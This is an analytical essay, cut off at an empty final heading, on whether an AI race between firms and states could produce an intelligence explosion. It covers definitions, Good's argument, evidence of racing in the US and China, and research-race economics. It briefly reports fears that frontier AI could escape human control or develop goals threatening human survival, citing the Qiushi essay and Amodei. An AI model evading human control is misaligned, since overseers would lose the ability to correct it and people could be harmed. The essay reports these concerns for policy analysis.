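# Could an AI race produce a technological singularity, and why do many geopolitical analyses defer the question?

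## What is being asked: races, take-off and the singularity

An AI race is a competition in which firms or states speed up AI development because they fear a rival will get ahead. A technological singularity usually means a point after which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee or control. The argument that a race could end in a singularity depends on a feedback loop. AI already does some AI research. If better AI speeds up that research, rivals who invest heavily in it might start an acceleration that none of them can control.

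Specialists in international relations have concentrated mostly on narrow AI, meaning AI for particular tasks such as recognising targets in images, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Choosing to leave more general and more powerful systems out of scope, or for later study, can be called deferral. Whether deferral is a sensible division of labour or a large gap in the analysis depends a good deal on how likely the acceleration is.

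### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, but definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the median human as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Rendall and colleagues compare AGI with the most competent humans. People who agree about the technology can therefore still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

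Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a gap as wide as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse. Genewein and colleagues propose a more testable standard, under which the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also need perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that plays the board game Go better than any human is still narrow AI, because its skill is limited to one domain.

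Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast take-off lasts months or a few years. Older writing may define "fast" more narrowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used it only for minutes, hours or days and called months or years "moderate".

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such changes do not require a singularity. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, through better chips (about 1.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (about threefold). At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The calculation assumes no new capabilities. Work that only the richest laboratories can now afford would become cheap,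 and that alone could reorganise a great many jobs and firms. The trend may not hold for a decade, and the most useful work may keep moving to larger, costlier models. But the scenario involves no runaway process, since costs fall at a steady rate and people could see the change coming.

A laboratory might also have a superintelligent system while most of the economy carried on much as before, at least for a time. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between demonstrating a capability, deploying it and transforming society, since each can have its own timetable.

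### Two senses of "singularity"

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI, which then helps to build its own successor. When this makes capabilities rise faster and faster, the process is an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", narrower than the loose sense of unforeseeable change and broader than the strict mathematical sense.

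In mathematics, the word marks a finite date at which a growing quantity reaches infinity. An illustration by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which both Chalmers and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quote, shows how that can happen. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research work, and AI systems of human ability take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up:

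2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ordinary exponential growth, with its constant doubling time, never does this.

Hardly anyone expects a real infinity. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule it out, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes in one. The model is supposed to fit for a while and then fail, and the dispute is over how long it fits. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed decades ago. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at any date, so someone can deny the mathematical singularity and still expect an extremely abrupt take-off. The strict sense of singularity describes a property of certain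 models, and the loose sense is the one that matters for the effects of an AI race.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic case in a few sentences of a paper mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Spelled out, with the steps that the original leaves unsaid, the reasoning goes like this:

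1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. Its successors can repeat the step, again and again.
5. The gains do not shrink, and the steps do not lengthen, so much that the process peters out.
6. Nothing prevents the machines, or the people in charge of them, from using this ability.
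7. Therefore machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good states the first three premises and says the conclusion follows "unquestionably", but those three premises do not establish it. Ord points out that the repetition in premise 4 is only implicit. The argument depends most on premise 5, which Thorstad disputes, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Premise 6 comes from Chalmers, who restates the argument with the proviso "absent defeaters" and names three kinds of defeater: disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

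Premise 3 also has a gap, because it does not obviously follow that a machine that designs better than any person can design something better than itself. Chalmers answers that humans designed the first such machine, so if it is better at design than they are, it can design something better than the best they could make, and therefore better than itself. This works if the designer was a lone inventor. But today's systems are built by large organisations with a lot of equipment, so the machine would have to outdo the whole organisation, which is harder than outdoing the cleverest individual.

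Good addressed two objections. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if a human-level machine were possible at all, doubling the cost would probably yield an ultraintelligent one. The other objection, from science fiction, was that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. Good answered that it could improve itself gradually instead. Good's famous remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" came with the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it.

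The accompanying forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century was wrong. That error counts against confident dates for premise 1 but does not affect the inference from the later premises.

Rivalry is relevant to premises 1 and 6. Competitors may build the first machine sooner than a single unhurried project would, and may find it harder to decide against using it.

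### Vinge and the futility of bans

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into wide use. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which existing models of the world must be discarded because something smarter than humans drives events. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected a glut of technical riches but no singularity. Such intelligence could come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

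The essay also makes an early link between competition and the singularity. Vinge argued that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so compelling that passing a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that human competition would favour more dangerous superhuman machines, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able.

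This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, provided the advantage is real and rivals can reach it. It is weaker against a ban that all the main competitors accept and can verify. Vinge asserts that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, but he offers little support for this beyond the appeal of the advantage. His claim is also about whether the singularity would arrive, and gives almost no indication of how much sooner a race would bring it.

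Rendall and colleagues add that the influence can also run in the other direction, because leaders' belief that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world can set off an intense arms race, whether or not the belief is true.

### What goes into an AI system

Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks, programs with an enormous number of adjustable values. Developers show the network examples, measure its errors, and use a procedure that adjusts the values to reduce them. They later train it further on feedback and on tasks whose results they can check. AI development depends on four inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI. Algorithms are the methods, and algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Data include human writing, images, computer code and, increasingly, material that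 AI systems generate. Research staff devise methods and test them in experiments, which also use compute.

Genewein and colleagues give rough estimates that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, with some estimates of the last nearer sixfold. Multiplying 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". If spending stopped growing and the other two rates held, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year. A large part of the pace therefore depends on the willingness of investors and governments to keep spending more, which is where fear of a rival could matter most directly. More money can also hire researchers, but it is much less reliable at producing new ideas.

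### Five questions in place of one

"Could an AI race produce a singularity?" combines several questions that involve very different kinds of evidence, so they are easier to judge separately.

1. **Is there a race?** Heavy spending is not enough. Firms or states must be going faster because of one another, and it matters whether they are chasing AGI or better products and weapons.
2. **Does the race speed up development?** Rivals bring in money and talent, but they may also duplicate work, keep secrets and cut each other off from chips.
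3. **Can AI research accelerate itself?** This is premise 5 of the argument above, and the most technical of the five.
4. **Would faster AI research transform the economy and the balance of power?** The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.
5. **Would rivals stop first?** They might do so by agreement, from fear, or because their own governments force them.

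A calculation with invented numbers shows how the answers combine. Say there is a 90 per cent chance of a real race, 70 per cent that it speeds development appreciably, 40 per cent that AI research then accelerates itself, 50 per cent that this transforms the economy and the balance of power, and 80 per cent that nobody stops beforehand. The chance of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 10 per cent, even though each step has at least a 40 per cent chance.

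Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is conditional on the answers before it, which is easy to get wrong because the questions are not independent. AI good enough to run its own research would probably be good at plenty of other work. If AI research does accelerate itself, the 50 per cent for economic and strategic effects should perhaps be 80, which would raise the total to about 16 per cent. But seeing AI research speed up by itself might frighten governments into an agreement, or it might equally convince each side that second place is intolerable. If fear cut the chance of nobody stopping from 80 per cent to 40, the total would fall back to about 8 per cent.

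The product is the chance that competition appreciably affects a runaway that then changes the world. This is narrower than the chance of transformative AI, which could arrive through falling costs alone, or of a singularity, which could happen without a race.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Current AI systems surpass people at many tasks, but their abilities remain uneven. Most researchers place AGI in the future, though Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think it has already arrived. Genewein and colleagues list recent results by AI, including a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force is applied, and a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks,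 and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

AI is also used to develop AI. Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, now play a crucial part in AI engineering, and that this is arguably the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues judge that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody yet knows at what point frictions will slow it.

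## Establishing who is racing, and for what

Two firms that release new AI models every few months may be racing, or each may simply be selling something that customers want. A race exists to the extent that one party would go slower if its rival disappeared. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from what the parties say they want, what they spend, when they release models, and what they do when a rival gets ahead.

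These kinds of evidence differ in strength. Statements are easy to make and usually aimed at an audience. A company that warns Congress about China, for example, may want subsidies or lighter rules. Spending requires a company to commit real money, but strong demand can explain it as well as fear of falling behind can. Release dates may bunch together only because every laboratory gets the new chips around the same time. A change of course soon after a rival's success is better evidence, especially if it involves a sacrifice, such as a price cut or a shortened safety test.

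Analysts also need to specify what the competitors are trying to win. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in one model would turn into military domination. Companies, governments and armed forces compete for different things, and people often cite evidence about one contest as if it settled questions about another.

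### Companies

The commercial race is the easiest to establish. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li describes an escalating "model race" in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026). In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. DeepSeek followed in August with the full version of V4 Pro, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3. All three companies published their models' weights, the adjustable values that let anyone with enough hardware run a model. They also charged a fraction of what comparable American models cost. On 10 August Meta released an open-weight version of its strongest model.

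Meta must have prepared that release well before July, so the dates alone do not show a reaction. The pattern over a longer period is more persuasive. In the commentary *同题异解*, Qiu Bing (邱, 2026) writes that Chinese firms chose open weights because they were short of computing power and had weaker brands, and that their cheap models then won over American developers and made the American industry reconsider open release.

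Chinese AI companies are also raising money quickly. Zhipu sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares on 9 July and committed to spending the proceeds by the end of 2027 (字母榜, *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*, 2026). By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent (Peng, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, 2026). But competing firms still weigh costs, and in April OpenAI suspended a large computing project in north-east England because electricity there was too expensive and grid connections took years.

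The behaviour of American laboratory leaders is perhaps the most revealing. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, collects their essays since 2024 and finds that they fear losing control of AI and want governments to impose checks, yet they keep building it. Bauschard notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns in a single essay that AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Someone who wants everyone to slow down but will not do so alone is behaving like a racer. These essays also advertise the power of the product, which is a reason for some scepticism, although it is unusual for advertising to call for regulation of one's own firm.

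Some of these companies are explicitly racing to build AGI, while others are competing for customers. The two aims are hard to separate as long as the same model serves both. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, though only a handful of organisations can now afford to work at the frontier.

### The United States government

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government create "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation was not binding, but Rendall and colleagues treat it as a landmark in the American narrative of an AI race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an outside report, later cited it as one of a growing number of calls for the government to help secure AI research. The report argues that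 private laboratories might be close to superintelligence and that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of them.

The Trump administration took up the language. Its 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and the administration has said it seeks "global AI dominance". In 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. Regulators had 60 days to work out what the new term meant in law, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

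Official actions fit the slogans less well. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would hardly sell its rival the chips to get there. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. On the day of the renaming order, the White House announced a voluntary safety agreement with the leading firms, and in November Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China.

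The talk of a race has been more consistent than the policy. The talk can still do harm, because private firms are the ones racing in the United States, and a government can speed them up without launching a Manhattan Project, by declining to regulate them.

### China

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously talk or act, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which concludes that American-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Some of those actors probably believe the story, but others may be inflating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside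 information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign dangers.

Even an early and forceful case for racing offers some support here. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned of what China could do "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". This wording implies that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet done so.

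Accounts of what Beijing wants instead mostly agree. Qiu contrasts American firms that bet on AGI with a Chinese emphasis on "industrial AI", which should modernise factories and raise output. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, calls the Americans sprinters and the Chinese marathon runners. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, sees China's AI effort as inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its control, which gives the Party a reason to be cautious about any system that might escape supervision.

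The contrary evidence comes mainly from laboratories. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told staff in July 2026 that the company would concentrate its resources over two years on long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and safety governance. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026), Tang calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

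In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-stage plan described in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). It is a research report, not a state programme, but its title shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion is not foreign to China. Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) had already reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American work on self-improving systems.

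The Chinese state is involved here too. In May 2026 China's national semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead an investment in DeepSeek, which would be the fund's first in a domestic language-model company, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). An article in The Wire China says it is a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic deployment means China is not "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously.

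Much of the apparent contradiction comes from using "China" to refer to different actors and "racing" to refer to different goals. Claims that China is not racing are mostly about the Party leadership and superintelligence, while the evidence of ambition is mostly about companies and AGI. jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese firms are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI being artificial superintelligence), meaning that they expect human-level systems and want to build them, but do not plan around something far beyond that. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the statements above better than a simple claim that China is or is not racing.

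Beijing's stated preference for a marathon is only limited evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence first. Dan Wang estimates, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, that American laboratories lead by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. A country that far behind would have good reason to play down a race whether or not it wanted to win. China's open-weight releases are better evidence, because leaders who expected the first superintelligence to confer lasting dominance would probably not let their best laboratories publish their strongest systems for rivals to download. A halt to these releases would be a warning sign, as would a state decision to pool the country's chips in one secret project.

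Chinese policy can also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that it has swung between growth and control since 2017 as the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position has shifted. Evidence from 2024 about what Beijing wanted may therefore be out of date, in either direction.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk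 in such an authoritative outlet.

The warning is a single sentence at the end of a list of dangers that includes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military systems that leave commanders less time to decide. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. jacquesthibs also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

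The proposals are much milder than the warning. The essay calls on governments to keep AI under human control at all times, set safety red lines, and build systems for monitoring and emergency response. It also calls for room for industrial experiments and full use of AI in the economy. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for a pause, a slowdown, a limit on computing power or restrictions on using AI to develop AI. It also criticises "individual countries" for unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs, which is plainly aimed at the United States.

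The essay is therefore good evidence that the fear of losing control has reached official Chinese debate, but not that Beijing would slow down. Rapley's account from September also suggests it would not. In that account, Americans are free to slow down if they fear that their own systems will escape control, but China does not intend to slow its own progress for their sake.

### Armed forces

Military competition in AI predates the current excitement about AGI. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, whose software picks out people and objects in drone footage. Robert Work, the official who first led the effort, worried about China's military use of the same technology. Chinese military officials have said they want commercial AI to help "narrow the gap" with the most advanced powers. Each side cites the other's progress as a reason for its own, as the definition of a race requires.

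An army doesn't need AGI to pursue drone swarms and faster command systems, because narrow AI is enough. Military spending has also been much smaller. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. DeepSeek's funding round five years later was at least seven times that figure.

General-purpose models are now blurring the boundary between commercial and military competition. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. American companies had built these models amid commercial rivalry, but Chen counted their existence as a military danger, without alleging that anyone had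 used them against China.

### How belief in a race can start one

International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. One state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response seems to confirm the first state's fear, so the two can end up racing even if neither wants to.

A small calculation with invented scores shows how much can depend on belief. Suppose a government values the outcomes as follows:

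- both sides hold back: 3
- it races alone: 2
- both race: 1
- it holds back while the other races: 0

Racing alone scores below shared restraint because the winner might lose control of what it builds. Let *p* be this government's estimate of the probability that its rival will race. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is below one half. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent holds back, but it races if speeches and leaked plans push its estimate to 60 per cent. The rival sees this and races too, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got from shared restraint.

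Suppose that racing while the rival holds back is worth 4, because the government thinks the first superintelligence would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Racing is then worth 4 − 3*p*, which is more than the 3 − 3*p* from restraint whatever the rival does. Assurances about the rival's intentions no longer help, so exaggerating the prize can do more damage than exaggerating the rival's speed.

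The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 illustrates part of this process. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and online publics in both countries discussed the model. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, took up talk of a "Sputnik moment". A House committee saw the chips as a gap in the controls and a reason for more of them, while Chinese state media saw them as proof that the blockade had failed and that Chinese firms should innovate on their own. R1 had needed only a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals required, yet American officials concluded that the country should build energy supplies and data centres faster.

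Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which are then treated as proof of the race. They also say that commentary about the race does not describe an existing fact. This is hard to accept as stated, because even a race that began as a story becomes real once both sides have built data centres and started reacting to each other.

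The Commission's proposal would push strongly in that direction. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American story takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

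### The opposite mistake

Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique addresses a story about states and does not cover the competition between companies, so it does not show that there is no AI race worth worrying about.

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out an argument common in American debates: AI development should slow down, but America cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. Even if the claim about China is wrong, every American laboratory could still be under pressure from the others. If Wang's figures are right, the best Chinese systems are six to nine months behind, so the rival most likely to take a leading American firm's customers, staff and investors next month is probably another American firm.

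The commercial race is also the one most directly connected to an intelligence explosion, because the leading companies are the ones now using AI to develop AI. Governments can speed them up, restrict their supply of chips or restrain them, but the feedback loop could begin inside a firm that was worried only about a domestic competitor.

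## Estimating how far competition speeds up AI development

A company that fears a rival can spend twice as much on AI research without making the research go twice as fast. Some of the extra money pushes up chip prices and researchers' salaries, and some pays for work that a competitor has already done in secret. How much sooner powerful AI arrives therefore depends on both how much extra effort the race produces and how much progress that effort yields.

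### How rivalry adds speed

Competition speeds up AI development most directly by increasing investment. A company that expects its rival to build a bigger data centre has a reason to build its own before it is sure of the demand, and investors who fear missing the winner will fund it.

Rivalry can also lead companies to release models earlier. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its Mythos model two months after that. An earlier release brings in revenue and user feedback sooner, but it does not always speed up research. If a company cuts its testing from three months to one while the next model is already in training, customers get the current model two months earlier, but the next model still arrives on its original date.

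Release dates are a poor guide to progress because companies use their best models internally first. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) discusses pretraining loss figures that Anthropic published in December. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. An internal model from August had almost the same loss as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the public in November.

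Bidding for researchers probably speeds up AI development less than one would expect from the salaries. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so in the short run higher pay mostly moves them from one laboratory to another. These moves speed up development if the new employer gives the researchers more computing power, and over several years high pay will also attract people from other fields.

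Finally, competitors have a reason to hand research to AI as soon as it is good enough, and perhaps a little before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own systems, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The effect on overall progress seemed much smaller. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd started from an outside estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. He estimated that this would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs compute.

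### The economics of a research race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagines several identical firms that all want to make the same discovery. The first to make it gets the whole prize. Each firm's spending buys it a certain chance of success per year, written *h*, and with *n* firms the expected wait is one divided by the sum of the chances:

expected wait = 1 / (*n* × *h*)

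One laboratory with a 10 per cent chance of success per year can expect to wait ten years. If a second laboratory joins with the same chance, the expected wait for the first success falls to 1/0.2, or five years.

The second laboratory may also change how hard the first one tries. In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. Once at least two firms are competing, each new rival lowers the others' chances of winning, so they spend less. The discovery still comes sooner, because the new firm adds more research than the others cut. If four laboratories each buy only a 7 per cent chance of success a year, the expected wait is 1/0.28, or about 3.6 years.

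In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption in Loury's model and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result. Their firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. A firm without rivals can go slowly because the prize will still be there next year. With several rivals, the prize may be gone by then, so a dollar that improves this year's chance of winning is worth more. If the four laboratories each raise their chance to 12 per cent a year, the expected wait falls to 1/0.48, or about two years.

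AI companies face both kinds of cost. A data centre requires a large commitment before anyone knows what it will produce, while a company can cut spending on salaries and rented computing later. So we can't tell from either model whether another competitor will make the existing ones try harder. But in both models, the discovery arrives sooner as more firms join.

The effect of competition on innovation is less clear in real industries, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, describes it as a long-running controversy. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors compared the patents of British firms and found that innovation peaked at a moderate level of competition. In their explanation, firms that are level with each other innovate to get ahead, but firms that are far behind have less reason to innovate when competition is so fierce that catching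 up would earn them little.

The leading AI companies look fairly level. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the group's capabilities index, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Aghion's account, rivalry should encourage innovation most when competitors are this close. But British patents are weak evidence about AI, and nobody has worked out where the AI industry sits on the curve.

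### From effort to speed: a worked example

Loury's sum treats each laboratory's chance of success as independent, so the tenth laboratory helps as much as the first. In practice, laboratories try many of the same ideas, and they find the easy ones first. One way to allow for this is to assume that speed grows with the square root of total effort. Doubling effort then multiplies speed by only about 1.41. Fourfold effort doubles the speed, shortening a ten-year path to five years, and shortening it to two and a half years would take sixteenfold effort.

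The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. With fourfold effort, the wait would be 6.6 years at an exponent of 0.3 and 3.3 years at 0.8.

Research effort can also grow more slowly than spending. If fourfold spending pushes up the price of chips and staff by a third, it buys only three times as much research, and with the exponent back at 0.5 the path takes 5.8 years. If secrecy also means that a third of this research repeats a competitor's unpublished work, the useful effort is only twice the original and the path takes about seven years, three fewer than without the race.

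### Duplication, secrecy and export controls

This kind of secrecy is easy to find. The independent evaluator METR examined internal evidence about the speed of research at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping failed experiments secret is especially wasteful, since each competitor may have to repeat them to learn that an idea does not work.

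In November 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories use such figures to set common limits on their pace. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), remarking that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Competitors can see a company's progress from its loss curve without learning its methods.

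Competition can also draw too many researchers into the same work. *On the direction of innovation* argues that researchers crowd into "hot" lines of work, which are not necessarily the most valuable and may consist of small improvements in a fertile area. If every laboratory is competing to build the best coding agent, nobody may work on an approach that would take ten years to produce results. But this crowding could bring an intelligence explosion closer, because laboratories also use coding agents to automate their own research.

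Loury concludes that firms in a race spend more than would be best for society and that too many firms may enter. Such a race is wasteful, but it can still be fast. Because firms duplicate each other's work, they progress more slowly than a joint project with the same resources would, but investors might never have supplied those resources without the race.

Export controls slow progress more directly, at least in the country they target. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. However, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that suggest smugglers evaded the controls by moving $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

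The effect on the global frontier is harder to judge. American companies already lead, so holding China back does not directly slow the most advanced work, and those companies still compete with one another. The chip shortage also gives Chinese firms a reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, and Americans can study those methods when the firms publish their models.

### Copying the leader

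A follower can save a great deal of work through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The follower does not need access to the stronger model's weights, and it does not have to work out for itself how to produce such good answers.

Distillation became a dispute between governments in 2026. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as standard. One American official told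 Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Public evidence about efficiency in general fits the second view. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment, accepts that distillation accounts for some of the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. But it compares three older families of models whose developers did not use distillation, and finds that one needed roughly a tenth of the others' compute to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Large differences in efficiency can evidently arise without copying. Only the companies' own records could show how much copying went on in 2026.

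Distillation mostly helps followers catch up, and it could either speed up or slow down the leaders. Suppose a new model would earn its maker $10 billion a year for two years. If a cheap copy takes away the market after six months, the model earns $5 billion instead of $20 billion, and the company has less reason to build it. However, Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests in research and its profit if it does not, and copying lowers both. A leader that stops investing may soon lose its existing customers, so it could feel more pressure to keep investing even as each new model earns less.

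### Chips and money

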